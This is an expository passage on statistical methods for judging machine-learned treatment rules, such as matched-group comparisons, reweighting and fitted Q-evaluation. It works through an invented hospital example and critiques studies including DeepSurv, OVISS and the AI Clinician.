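The main objection to all of these tests is that the designer decides what the algorithm will find. At the invented hospital, the drug raises survival in mild cases by 5 points, and "treat all" is the best rule. If the programmer set this effect to −5 points instead, "treat all" would have a value of 72.5% and "treat only severe" would have 75%. A paper could then report that its personalised rule beats treating everyone, but only because the programmer chose a negative effect for mild cases.

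Real simulations contain choices of this kind. The hazards in DeepSurv's simulated trial were proportional, as the model assumes. EpiCare's designers gave every hidden state at least one effective treatment, so an algorithm that can tell the states apart always has something to gain. They also had to invent the standard of care, and a more capable simulated clinician would have shrunk the algorithms' advantage. In the simulated prostate cancer study described earlier, the result depended on the definition of progression. Designers can reduce the problem by varying their assumptions, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues did, but they also choose how far to vary them.

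A method's failure in a simulation is stronger evidence than its success, because the conditions are usually easier than in a hospital. The data are complete and there is often no hidden confounding. A method that cannot find the correct answer under those conditions is unlikely to find it when doctors have acted on things they did not record. Researchers can also plant a known fault, such as a mistake in the timing of the data, and test whether a method detects it.

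A simulator can be harder than reality. By design, EpiCare has short episodes and symptoms that do not distinguish one state from another, so its results may be too pessimistic for a disease with clear stages. But the evaluation methods that did badly in EpiCare had 131,072 randomised episodes per disease. Researchers apply the same methods to intensive-care records, which are usually fewer and never randomised.

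## Comparing patients who did and did not receive the recommended treatment

Outside a simulator, researchers often test a learned rule on past patients. They apply the rule to each patient's data and divide the patients into a matched group, who received the recommended treatment, and an unmatched group, who did not. They then compare the groups' survival using Kaplan–Meier curves and a log-rank test. If the matched patients lived longer, the researchers conclude that following the rule would lengthen lives.

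The design is common in cancer research. Vadher, Baraiya and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Chemotherapy Regimen Selection and Its Effects on Clinical Outcomes*, searched four databases for studies that used AI to help choose, intensify or reduce chemotherapy and that compared the result with doctors' decisions or guidelines. Of 1,409 records, 15 studies qualified, almost all retrospective. These studies frequently compared treatment "consistent" with the model's recommendation against "inconsistent" treatment. The reviewers rated five of the 15 studies as having an unclear risk of bias and the other ten as high risk, in each case because of the analysis.

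One of the 15 studies covered 20,443 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They were diagnosed between 2005 and 2015, before the model existed, so no doctor had seen its advice. Patients in the consistent group, who happened to get the treatment the model would later have chosen, died at 0.53 times the rate of the others, or 0.65 times after adjustment for recorded differences between the groups.

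### DeepSurv on breast cancer

Katzman and colleagues applied the same comparison to real patients after trying it on simulated ones. They trained DeepSurv on 1,546 women from a Rotterdam tumour bank whose breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and tested it on 686 women from a trial by the German Breast Cancer Study Group. The model recommended whether to give tamoxifen, a hormone treatment that stops oestrogen from feeding the tumour. Median survival was 40.1 months among patients who received the recommended treatment and 31.8 months among those who did not, a significant difference by the log-rank test. The random survival forest gave a similar gap, 39.0 months against 30.8, but it was not significant. Katzman and colleagues concluded that patients would live significantly longer if they all followed DeepSurv's recommendations.

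They described the German data as coming from a randomised trial, which is only partly right. According to *Tree-based exploratory identification of predictive biomarkers in non-randomized data*, 720 women entered the study, and each either accepted randomisation or had a treatment that she or her doctor chose. Only 473 were randomised, according to the trial's report, *Randomized 2 x 2 trial evaluating hormonal treatment*. So at least 213 of DeepSurv's 686 test patients, nearly a third, had a treatment that they or their doctors had chosen. The share must be higher for tamoxifen alone, because from December 1986 the trial stopped randomising premenopausal women to it, although it still assigned them at random to three or six cycles of chemotherapy.

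The test did not measure length of life either. *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* (Royston and Altman, 2013) describes the same two sets of patients and defines the outcome as recurrence-free survival, the time from surgery until the cancer returns or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Of the 686 German women, 299 relapsed or died, which agrees with Katzman and colleagues' statement that 56% were censored. Katzman and colleagues also wrote that nearly 90% of the Rotterdam patients had an observed death time, but that figure seems to come from a misreading. Royston and Altman cut off the Rotterdam follow-up at 84 months and noted that 965 of the 1,080 relapses and deaths, nearly 90%, had happened by then. This means that 62% of the 1,546 Rotterdam women had relapsed or died by the cutoff.

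The two medians also look too short. If they were right, half of the matched women would have relapsed or died within 40 months, and half of the unmatched women within 32. Yet only 44% of the test patients relapsed or died during the study, which followed some women for seven years and had a median follow-up of 56 months among the randomised women. Katzman and colleagues probably took the median of the recorded times without correcting for censoring, so a woman who left the study in good health at month 30 would count the same as one who relapsed then. The log-rank test allows for censoring, so this error would distort the medians but not the test result.

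Katzman and colleagues again left out the ordinary Cox model, whose matched and unmatched groups would have been the women with and without tamoxifen. Readers needed that comparison to judge DeepSurv. Among the randomised women, those on tamoxifen relapsed or died at 0.75 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.54 to 1.04. If DeepSurv recommended tamoxifen to nearly everyone, its matched group would be mostly women on tamoxifen, and the two groups' curves could separate without any personalisation. Katzman and colleagues do not report how many women DeepSurv recommended the drug for.

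### Later studies with the same design

Other teams have reused both the comparison and the software. In *Development of PDAC diagnosis and prognosis evaluation models based on machine learning*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSurv on 117 people with pancreatic cancer followed for 12 months, using several network settings that Katzman and colleagues had tuned for the German breast cancer patients. They used the model to recommend targeted drugs, immunotherapy or surgery, and judged from the survival curves that its advice could help patients live longer. But surgeons operate on pancreatic cancer only when they think they can remove the tumour and the patient will withstand the operation, so patients who had surgery would probably have outlived the others even if the operation did nothing.

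Xiang, Fu and Yang (2025) had far more data in *Evaluating treatment strategies and machine learning based treatment recommendation system*. They built a treatment rule for people aged 65 or over with high-grade glioma, a group of fast-growing brain tumours that includes glioblastoma. Their data came from 3,849 patients in SEER, a US cancer registry. They trained a random survival forest on 3,079 of these patients and kept 770 for testing. The forest predicted each patient's survival under 12 combinations of surgery (none, partial or complete removal of the visible tumour), chemotherapy and radiotherapy, and the rule recommended the combination with the best predicted survival.

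Among the test patients, 34.9% of the matched group (confidence interval 26.9% to 45.2%) were alive after 18 months, compared with 15.8% of the unmatched group (13.3% to 18.9%). The widths of these intervals suggest that the matched group contained only about 110 of the 770 patients. Each unmatched patient had received one of the eleven other combinations, which included no treatment.

SEER does not record other illnesses or performance status, a standard score of how well a patient copes with daily activities. Doctors are more likely to offer major surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy to fitter patients, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the benefit of aggressive treatment. In their training data, before any adjustment, patients who had chemotherapy died at 0.46 times the rate of those who did not. A rule learned from such records will tend to favour intensive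 treatment, and the patients who received the treatment it recommended will tend to be those who were fit enough for it.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 65 patients from their own hospital in Chongqing. After 18 months, 47.9% of matched patients and 37.9% of unmatched patients were alive. They describe the matched group's survival as significantly better, but the 18-month figures do not support this, because the matched group's interval (19.6% to 100%) contains the unmatched group's (23.8% to 60.3%).

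*Exploring personalized neoadjuvant therapy selection strategies in breast cancer* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported its weak results more plainly. The researchers trained a model on clinical data, MRI scans and medical reports from 655 breast cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery, and tested it on another 655 from the same Dutch hospital. The model recommended a milder regimen, a stronger one or entry into a clinical trial. The researchers grouped patients by the regimen they had received and, within each group, compared those the model would have moved to a stronger regimen or a trial with the rest. The hazard ratios for death in the six comparisons ranged from 1.39 to 4.66, but every confidence interval included 1. The narrowest ran from 0.98 to 4.47, and the widest from 0.13 to 33.42.

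Even with enough patients to make those differences significant, the comparison would show little about the recommendations. Everyone in a group had the same type of treatment, so a hazard ratio above 1 means that the model picked out patients who did badly on that treatment. They might have done just as badly on the stronger regimen. Han and colleagues similarly note that patients for whom the model recommended a milder regimen than the one they received might not have done as well on the milder one.

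### The comparison at the invented hospital

If severity is the only confounder, we know the true value of every rule at the invented hospital, so we can use this example to see how misleading the comparison can be. The table shows the comparison using the records of the 1,000 patients.

| Rule | True value | Matched patients alive | Unmatched patients alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all | 77.5% | 335 of 500 (67%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
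| Treat only severe | 75% | 600 of 800 (75%) | 145 of 200 (72.5%) |
| Treat only mild | 72.5% | 145 of 200 (72.5%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Treat none | 70% | 410 of 500 (82%) | 335 of 500 (67%) |

The best rule appears to lower survival by 15 points, and the worst rule appears to raise it by 15. The "treat all" row is the raw comparison of treated and untreated patients, which severity distorts, and the "treat none" row is the same comparison reversed. A significance test does not help, because it only checks whether the groups' survival differs, whatever the reason. Chance alone would produce a 15-point gap between two groups of 500 less than once in ten million tries, so the test would strongly support the worst rule.

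The comparison gives the right answer for "treat only severe" only because doctors' choices happened to match that rule equally often for severe and mild patients. They gave the drug to 80% of severe patients and withheld it from 80% of mild ones, so the matched group has the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole hospital. If the chance of matching depends on anything that also affects survival, the matched patients do not represent the population.

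### When chance assigns the treatment

Assigning the drug by coin flip would remove this distortion, as it did in DeepSurv's simulated trial. If the hospital's doctors had done this, the matched patients under "treat only severe" would be about 250 severe patients with the drug and 250 mild patients without it, and 75% of them would survive. The unmatched patients would be about 250 severe patients without the drug and 250 mild patients with it, and 72.5% would survive. These percentages correctly estimate survival under the rule and under its opposite, "treat only mild", respectively.

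If d̄(x) = 1 − d(x) is the opposite of rule d, and τ(x) is again the treatment effect, the gap between the groups estimates

V(d) − V(d̄) = E[(2d(X) − 1) τ(X)]

The gap V(d) − V(d̄) adds the treatment effects of the patients whom the rule treats and subtracts those of the patients it leaves untreated. Every patient gets the drug under exactly one of the two rules, so V(d) + V(d̄) equals the value of treating everyone plus the value of treating no one. The gap is therefore twice the gain from following d instead of treating a random half of the patients. At the hospital, treating a random half gives 73.75% survival and following d gives 75%, so the gap is 2 × (75 − 73.75) = 2.5 points. It is easy to do better than treating a random half when the drug helps most people.

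Suppose the drug raised every patient's chance of survival by the same 7.5 points, from 70% to 77.5%, so that there was nothing to personalise. Survival would be 76.75% under a rule that recommended the drug to an arbitrary 90% of patients, and 70.75% under the opposite rule. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendation would therefore do 6 points better than the others, and this difference would be statistically significant in a large enough trial. A paper could present this as successful personalisation, even though survival under the rule is 0.75 points lower than if everyone received the drug.

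Something similar may have happened in the glioblastoma study in the 2026 review. Of its 20,443 patients, 18,354 had chemotherapy with their radiotherapy, and the rest had radiotherapy alone. If the model recommended the combination to most people, the hazard ratio largely measures the benefit of adding chemotherapy. Researchers with trial data can check for this without collecting more, by comparing the model's rule with treating everyone and treating no one. Survival in the treated and untreated arms estimates the results of those two policies. At the coin-flip hospital, 77.5% of the treated arm would survive, 2.5 percentage points more than under the rule that treats only severe cases.

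Randomisation with unequal odds brings back the original problem. Suppose the trial had given the drug to a random third of patients. Under "treat only severe", a severe patient would have a one-in-three chance of matching and a mild patient a two-in-three chance. The matched group would have about 167 severe patients with the drug and 333 mild patients without it. Survival would be 80% in the matched group and 65% in the unmatched group, a gap of 15 points instead of the 2.5 points with equal odds. Analysts can correct this by weighting each patient by one divided by their chance of being matched.

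In DeepSurv's German data, 246 of the 686 women (36%) received tamoxifen, and Katzman and colleagues applied no weights. The result could therefore contain this distortion if the women for whom the network recommended against the drug had a better or worse outlook than the others.

### Mortality against distance from the recommended dose

When the dose of a treatment varies, few patients receive exactly the recommended amount. Some researchers therefore subtract the recommended dose from the dose each patient received and plot mortality against the difference. If the plot is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality at zero, they take this as evidence that patients do better the closer their dose is to the recommended one.

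*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tests this method on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers trained a policy to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. The policy's plots had the expected U shape, but so did the plots for a rule that picked doses at random and a rule that never gave either treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

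Part of the explanation is that doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die. The rest is how the researchers divided up the doses. The policy could choose no treatment or one of four levels, each representing a quarter of the doses that doctors had given. Most of those doses were small and a few were very large, so every level except the highest was close to zero on the scale of the plot. If the levels were 0, 1, 2, 4 and 40 units, for example, a patient who got 30 units would be 30 units away from a recommendation of nothing and 26 units away from a recommendation of 4. For most patients, the distance from the recommended dose is therefore roughly the dose itself, whichever rule made the recommendation. Differences in severity also explain why "treat none" reached 82% at the invented hospital, since the patients who went without the drug were mostly mild cases.

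Dividing the dose range into equal steps would reduce the problem, but almost all patients would then fall into the lowest few steps, leaving very few severe cases in the higher ones. The researchers advise against the method and suggest asking expert clinicians whether the policy's recommendations make sense.

### Trial emulation and immortal time

Analysts can fix much of what is wrong with the matched comparison by planning it like a trial. In trial emulation, they first write down who could join the randomised trial they would run if they could, which ways of treating patients it would compare, when follow-up would start and which outcome it would count. They then select and analyse the records to resemble that trial as closely as possible. Since nobody assigned the treatments at random, they adjust for the recorded factors that influenced the choice of treatment. At the invented hospital,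 adjusting for severity changes the matched and unmatched figures for "treat all" to 77.5% and 70%, the true values of that rule and its opposite.

The start of follow-up needs as much care as severity. In a trial, patients qualify, receive their assignment and begin follow-up at the same moment, called time zero. In medical records, these events can happen days or months apart. If patients must survive for a while before they can count as treated, the treated group's survival time includes a period when none of them could have died. Epidemiologists call the resulting error immortal time bias.

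Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a different hospital, and doctors plan to give 500 of them a useless drug starting 10 days after arrival. In each half, 100 patients die before day 10 and another 100 die later in the year, so one-year survival is 60% in both. An analyst who sorts the records by treatment received will count the 100 patients who died before their planned treatment as untreated. The treated group then has 100 deaths among 400 patients, and the untreated group has 300 deaths among 600, so the useless drug seems to raise survival from 50% to 75%.

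One solution is to start follow-up on day 10 for everyone. Each half then has 400 patients and 100 deaths, and the difference disappears. Another is to divide follow-up into short intervals and reclassify each patient in each one, so that the days before the drug count as untreated time even for patients who get it later.

The glioma registry data are open to this bias. SEER counts survival from diagnosis, but patients usually start chemotherapy and radiotherapy some weeks after surgery. Half of the patients died within about six months. The analysis puts those who died soon after surgery in the surgery-alone group, although they had no chance to receive further treatment. One-year survival was 16.6% after surgery alone and 43.0% after surgery with chemotherapy and radiotherapy. When Xiang and colleagues paired patients from the two groups who were similar in eight respects, including age,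 tumour size and marital status, the figures were almost the same, at 17.5% and 42.9%. Such pairing cannot remove the effect of early deaths, which Xiang and colleagues do not discuss. The forest was trained on records with the same problem, and the comparison of patients who did and did not receive the recommended treatment also relied on them.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) took many of these precautions in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS). In septic shock, an infection causes blood pressure to fall dangerously low. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, if the response is poor, but guidelines do not specify exactly when. The researchers used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin,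 then evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

The analysis followed every patient from the onset of shock and divided up to 120 hours of care into one-hour blocks. A block counted as concordant if the doctors' decision to start vasopressin or not matched the rule's recommendation. A patient could be concordant at hour 3 and discordant at hour 4, and a patient who died at hour 5 contributed only the hours before death. No patient had to survive until a later treatment to enter the concordant group, so the analysis avoids the error in the example of the useless drug.

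To adjust for severity, Kalimouttou and colleagues gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition at that hour. This balances the concordant and discordant groups on the recorded measurements. The weights accounted for baseline characteristics and hourly changes in each patient's condition.

The odds of dying in hospital (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were lower when care agreed with the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule also tended to recommend starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine.

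Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the learned rule with simple ones. One started vasopressin when blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, passed a threshold, another when the norepinephrine dose did, and a third when blood pressure was still low 12 hours after the onset of shock. All three were associated with significantly higher odds of death than the doctors' own decisions. The learned rule recommends vasopressin for almost nine patients in ten, so a natural comparison is giving it to everyone early. The study included a rule that always starts it two hours after onset, and its odds ratio for death was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30.

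The researchers included the two-hour rule as a falsification test, a check in which they expected to find no association. That was an odd choice, because if early vasopressin saves lives, a two-hour rule might save some too. But the two-hour rule works well as a near-constant baseline, and the learned rule did better. In another falsification test, they checked whether agreement with the learned rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, which it should not. They found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44).

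#### How much hidden confounding would explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, which is the strength a hidden factor would need in order to account for the whole result. For a risk ratio r above 1, the formula is

E = r + √(r(r − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and inverting it gives r = 1.11 and E = 1.46, which matches the published figure. To explain away the result, a hidden factor would have to make both death and agreement with the rule about 1.46 times as likely, beyond what the recorded measurements explain. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor would be enough to make the result non-significant.

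Neither figure is high. At the invented hospital, severe patients were four times as likely as mild ones to get the drug and at least five times as likely to die. The septic shock records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of a more watchful team. In that case, some of the benefit would come from the team's general care, and a hospital that changed only the timing of the drug would not get that part.

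The result for kidney support is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). In *OVISS* (2025), an appraisal for The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research, Hrishee Vaidya notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials did not test this rule's timing, so they do not directly contradict the OVISS study. But more than halving the odds would be a much larger effect than they found, and hidden differences between patients could produce it.

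#### What remains uncertain

The result depends on choices in the analysis. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave future rewards slightly less weight during training, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). With two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward, the association was no longer significant. In the largest dataset, adding characteristics of the hospital and the intensive-care unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

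The Bottom Line's appraisal questions the policy's reward. The policy lost 20 points when a patient died and gained one for each hour of survival, along with points for improvements in measurements such as lactate. Without the points for measurements, a patient who recovers and moves to a ward after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies after 44 hours. Vaidya also points out that the records lacked much of the information doctors use at the bedside, including heart ultrasound and tests of whether a patient responds to fluids.

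Another concern in the appraisal is overlap. The rule often recommended a different treatment from the one doctors chose, so the records contain few patients who received what it recommended, and those few can get very large weights. The researchers capped the largest weights to keep the estimate stable. Capping introduces some bias, and Vaidya says readers would need to know how many weights it affected.

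Exact agreement was rare. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it at some point, only 338 (14%) got it in the hour the rule had picked. The odds ratio therefore describes agreement hour by hour, and few records show doctors following the rule from start to finish. Like the simple matched design, it also compares agreement with disagreement. Doctors already agreed with the rule in some hours, so adopting it would help their patients less than the ratio of 0.81 suggests.

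Vaidya still favours testing this kind of system on real patients, with a clinician checking that its decisions are safe. Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomised trials should come before any bedside use.

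## Estimating a rule's survival from past records by reweighting

Kalimouttou and colleagues gave extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition, which made the two groups they compared more alike. Analysts can use the same kind of weight to estimate a rule's value, V(d), and compare the rule with current practice, treating everyone and treating no one. Comparing patients whose treatment matched the rule with those whose treatment did not doesn't allow this.

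### Weighting a single decision

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many patients at the invented hospital would survive a year if nobody received the drug. Of the 500 untreated patients, 82% survived, but 400 of those 500 were mild cases, and only half of the hospital's patients are mild. The analyst therefore counts each of the 100 untreated severe patients five times, to represent all 500 severe patients, and each of the 400 untreated mild patients 1.25 times, to represent all 500 mild patients.

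| Untreated patients | Number | Alive at one year | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Mild | 400 | 360 | 1.25 | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 410 | | 1,000 | 700 |

The weighted survival rate is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, which is the true value of "treat none". The same calculation on the treated patients gives 77.5%, the true value of "treat all". The raw comparison had ranked these two rules in the wrong order.

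Inverse-probability weighting gives each patient whose treatment matched the rule a weight of one divided by the probability that a similar patient's treatment would match, and gives all other patients a weight of zero.

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ, where wᵢ = 1{Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} / P(Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ)

The term 1{Aᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} equals 1 if patient i received the recommended treatment and 0 otherwise. Suppose a share p of the patients of one type received the recommended treatment. If no hidden factor influenced both treatment and survival, their average outcome is the one the whole type would have had under the rule, and dividing by p scales their total outcome up to represent the whole type. This is impossible if p is zero, and it gives the wrong answer if the records lack a confounder. For example, an analyst without data on severity would estimate that every patient had an even chance of going untreated,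 give each untreated patient a weight of 2, and get 82% again.

Large weights make an estimate less precise, because chance events in a few patients count several times over. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For "treat none", the effective sample size is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 400 × 1.25²) = 320, so the 500 untreated patients carry as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is about 2.6 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points if the hospital had left all 1,000 patients untreated. The records hold less evidence about a rule the further it departs from current practice, so the effective sample size is 800 for "treat only severe", which doctors already mostly followed, and 200 for "treat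 only mild", which they mostly did not.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of weighting importance sampling. In a small sample, it can produce survival estimates above 100%. If three of ten patients happened to be untreated severe cases who survived, each with a weight of 5, they alone would bring the estimate for "treat none" to 3 × 5 / 10 = 150%. Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

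### Adding a model of the outcome

An analyst can also predict the missing outcomes instead of using weights. A model m(x, a) estimates the chance that a patient with data x survives under treatment a, and the analyst averages its predictions for the treatments that the rule recommends. At the hospital, a model that uses severity predicts that 50% of severe patients and 90% of mild patients would survive untreated, an average of 70% across all patients. A model that leaves out severity predicts 82% survival without treatment for every patient, and there are no weights to correct the error.

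The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's average prediction and adds the model's errors on the matched patients, multiplied by their weights:

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ [m(Xᵢ, d(Xᵢ)) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ))]

The model that predicts 82% survival for everyone predicts 82 survivors among the 100 untreated severe patients, but 50 survived, an error of −32. Among the 400 untreated mild patients it predicts 328 survivors, but 360 survived, an error of +32. With the correct weights, the total error is 5 × (−32) + 1.25 × 32 = −120, or −12 percentage points across 1,000 patients. Adding this to 82% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

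The estimate is also correct with bad weights if the model is right. A model that predicts 50% and 90% has no error in either group, so the weighted correction is zero whatever the weights are. The table gives the estimate for "treat none" in each case.

| Outcome model | Correct weights (5 and 1.25) | Weights that ignore severity (2 for all) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses severity | 70% | 70% |
| Ignores severity | 70% | 82% |

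Doubly robust estimators offer less protection than their name suggests, because an unrecorded confounder makes both the weights and the outcome model wrong. Zhao notes that in clinical reinforcement learning, even sophisticated doubly robust estimators are limited by what the records contain about patients and doctors' decisions.

### Patients who leave before the end

The invented hospital traced every patient for a year. Suppose instead that 20% of the untreated severe patients and 10% of the untreated mild ones left before the year ended, for reasons unrelated to their health. The hospital would then observe 40 of the 50 severe survivors and 324 of the 360 mild ones. Counting only those would give an estimated survival under "treat none" of (5 × 40 + 1.25 × 324) / 1,000 = 60.5%.

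Kubota and colleagues, who proved that this naive approach underestimates survival, correct it with another weight. They divide each observed survivor by G(t | x, a), the probability that such a patient is still under observation at time t:

V̂(d, t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 1{Tᵢ > t} / G(t | Xᵢ, Aᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the recorded follow-up time. The severe survivors' weight rises from 5 to 5/0.8 = 6.25 and the mild survivors' weight rises from 1.25 to 1.25/0.9 = 1.39, which brings the estimate back to 70%. Adding up the survival estimates at all times up to a chosen horizon gives the restricted mean survival time.

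Kubota and colleagues also derive a doubly robust version. It is unbiased if the model of who leaves follow-up is right and either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model is also right. Heavy censoring also makes the estimate noisy. For patients with survival probability S and probability G of remaining in follow-up, the outcome contributes a variance of S/G − S². If S is 70%, that is 0.21 with complete follow-up and 0.91 when half of the patients have left. The researchers tested their estimators on simulated datasets of 500 to 10,000 records with 10% to 50% censoring, and the doubly robust version was the most accurate. They had no patient data. Their real data came from Starbucks promotional offers, where the outcome was the time between a customer's purchases.

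These estimates assume that patients who leave are like similar patients who stay. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study repeated decisions where this assumption fails. They prove that standard estimates remain unbiased if the recorded data fully explain who drops out, but can be biased if dropout depends on the patient's next, unseen condition. In a widely used set of sepsis records, patients who died had shorter records and higher organ-failure scores, so an analysis of those scores that ignores the deaths can underestimate the effect of treatment. Wang and colleagues propose weighting the remaining records by the inverse of the probability of staying. As with any censoring, the data alone cannot show whether this correction is needed.

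### Sequences of decisions

When doctors make many decisions about the same patient, the weight is a product with one factor for each decision:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

At each step t, sₜ is the patient's condition and aₜ is the treatment the doctors gave. The numerator is the probability that the rule chooses aₜ for a patient in condition sₜ, and the denominator is the probability that doctors do. If the rule recommends exactly one treatment for each condition, the numerator is 1 when the doctors gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so one disagreement removes the patient from the estimate. Suppose a patient had two treatment decisions and the doctors followed the rule both times. If doctors follow it for 80% of patients in the same condition at the first decision and 50% at the second, the patient's weight is 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5.

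Patients whose treatment matches the rule throughout quickly become rare as the number of decisions grows. Sepsis researchers usually divide care into four-hour steps, and an average stay lasts about 13 steps. If doctors have an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the rule at each step, about one patient in 8,192 (2¹³) will match at all 13. A dataset of a few thousand patients may contain no such patient, and any it did contain would have a weight of 8,192.

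| Agreement at each step | Patients who match at all 13 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8,192 |
| 80% | 1 in 18 |
| 90% | 1 in 4 |
| 95% | 1 in 2 |

Patients whose treatment matches the rule tend to be unusual. Someone who leaves intensive care after three steps has only three treatment decisions that could differ from the rule, and short stays are more common among the less sick.

Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate within the possible range, but it averages over the same few patients. Per-decision weighting, another common variant, multiplies each reward only by the weighting factors for decisions up to that point. This helps in diabetes, where glucose readings can provide a reward at every step, but makes little difference when the only reward is survival at the end.

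Researchers must also estimate the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, and small errors in these estimates compound over successive decisions. If the true probability that a doctor agrees with the rule is 0.5 at each of 13 steps but the estimate is 0.55, a patient whose treatment matched the rule at every step gets 29% of the correct weight.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of ratios by extending the outcome model to sequences of treatments. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward if a patient in condition s gets treatment a now and then follows the rule.

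1. The analyst splits every patient's record into single steps, each with a condition s, a treatment a, a reward r and the next condition s′.
2. The analyst starts with a rough guess for Q, such as zero everywhere.
3. For each step, the analyst calculates a target, r + γQ(s′, d(s′)). The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count a little less. If the record ends at that step, the target is just r.
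4. The analyst fits a model that predicts the targets from s and a, and uses it as the new Q.
5. The analyst repeats steps 3 and 4 until Q stops changing, then averages Q(s₀, d(s₀)) over the patients' first recorded conditions s₀.

Each round of fitted Q-evaluation carries the final outcome one step further back. Suppose an illness lasts two days and patients are either stable or unstable on day two. Under the treatment the rule recommends for day two, 90% of stable patients and 50% of unstable patients survive. If 70% of those who got the drug on day one were stable on day two, the estimated survival for giving the drug on day one and following the rule on day two is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. The 70% is calculated from everyone who got the drug on day one, including patients whose day-two treatment differed from the rule's recommendation. The method can therefore use records from patients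 whose care matched the rule only some of the time.

The model has to make a prediction for every treatment the rule recommends, even if doctors almost never gave it to similar patients. Those predictions are extrapolations, and the procedure does not flag them. The patient's recorded condition must also include everything about their past that affects what happens next.

The doubly robust estimator for sequences starts from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate. At each step it adds the difference between the target and the prediction, multiplied by the patient's weight so far. How well it can correct errors in Q is limited by the data from the weighted patients.

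### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known medical use of these methods, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours. The researchers trained it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital, from the public MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units in the United States.

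The researchers collected 48 variables over up to 72 hours and used a clustering algorithm to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of two drugs gave 25 possible treatments. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, leaving out moves that occurred fewer than five times. They assigned 100 points for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, then used the counts to find the treatment with the highest expected score in each state.

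Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model, each from a different random 80% of the Boston patients, and used weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% to estimate the value of each learned policy. To avoid weights of zero, they evaluated a softened policy that gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the rest of the time. They kept the version with the highest 95% lower confidence bound and applied it to the second database, where the outcome was death in hospital. The median estimate was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors. They concluded that the system's choices had, on average, a reliably higher value than the clinicians'. In the U-curve comparison, they also reported that mortality was lowest when doses matched the recommendation. They called for prospective trials and noted that even a small reduction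 in sepsis deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

Softening does little to increase the number of patients who count. If doctors were equally likely to give either of two treatments, a patient who got the recommended one has a factor 2,376 times as large as a patient who got the other (0.99 divided by 0.01/24). One disagreement therefore reduces a patient's weight almost as much as it did before softening.

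Converting the scores into deaths makes the headline result hard to believe. The researchers discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a survivor with a full 72-hour record scores about 84 points and a patient who dies scores about −84. In the second database 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which gives the doctors a score of (0.836 − 0.164) × 84 = 56, close to the published 56.9. By the same arithmetic, a score of 84.5 means almost nobody would die. Better dosing of two drugs is unlikely to eliminate deaths from sepsis. More plausibly, nearly all the weight fell on patients who survived.

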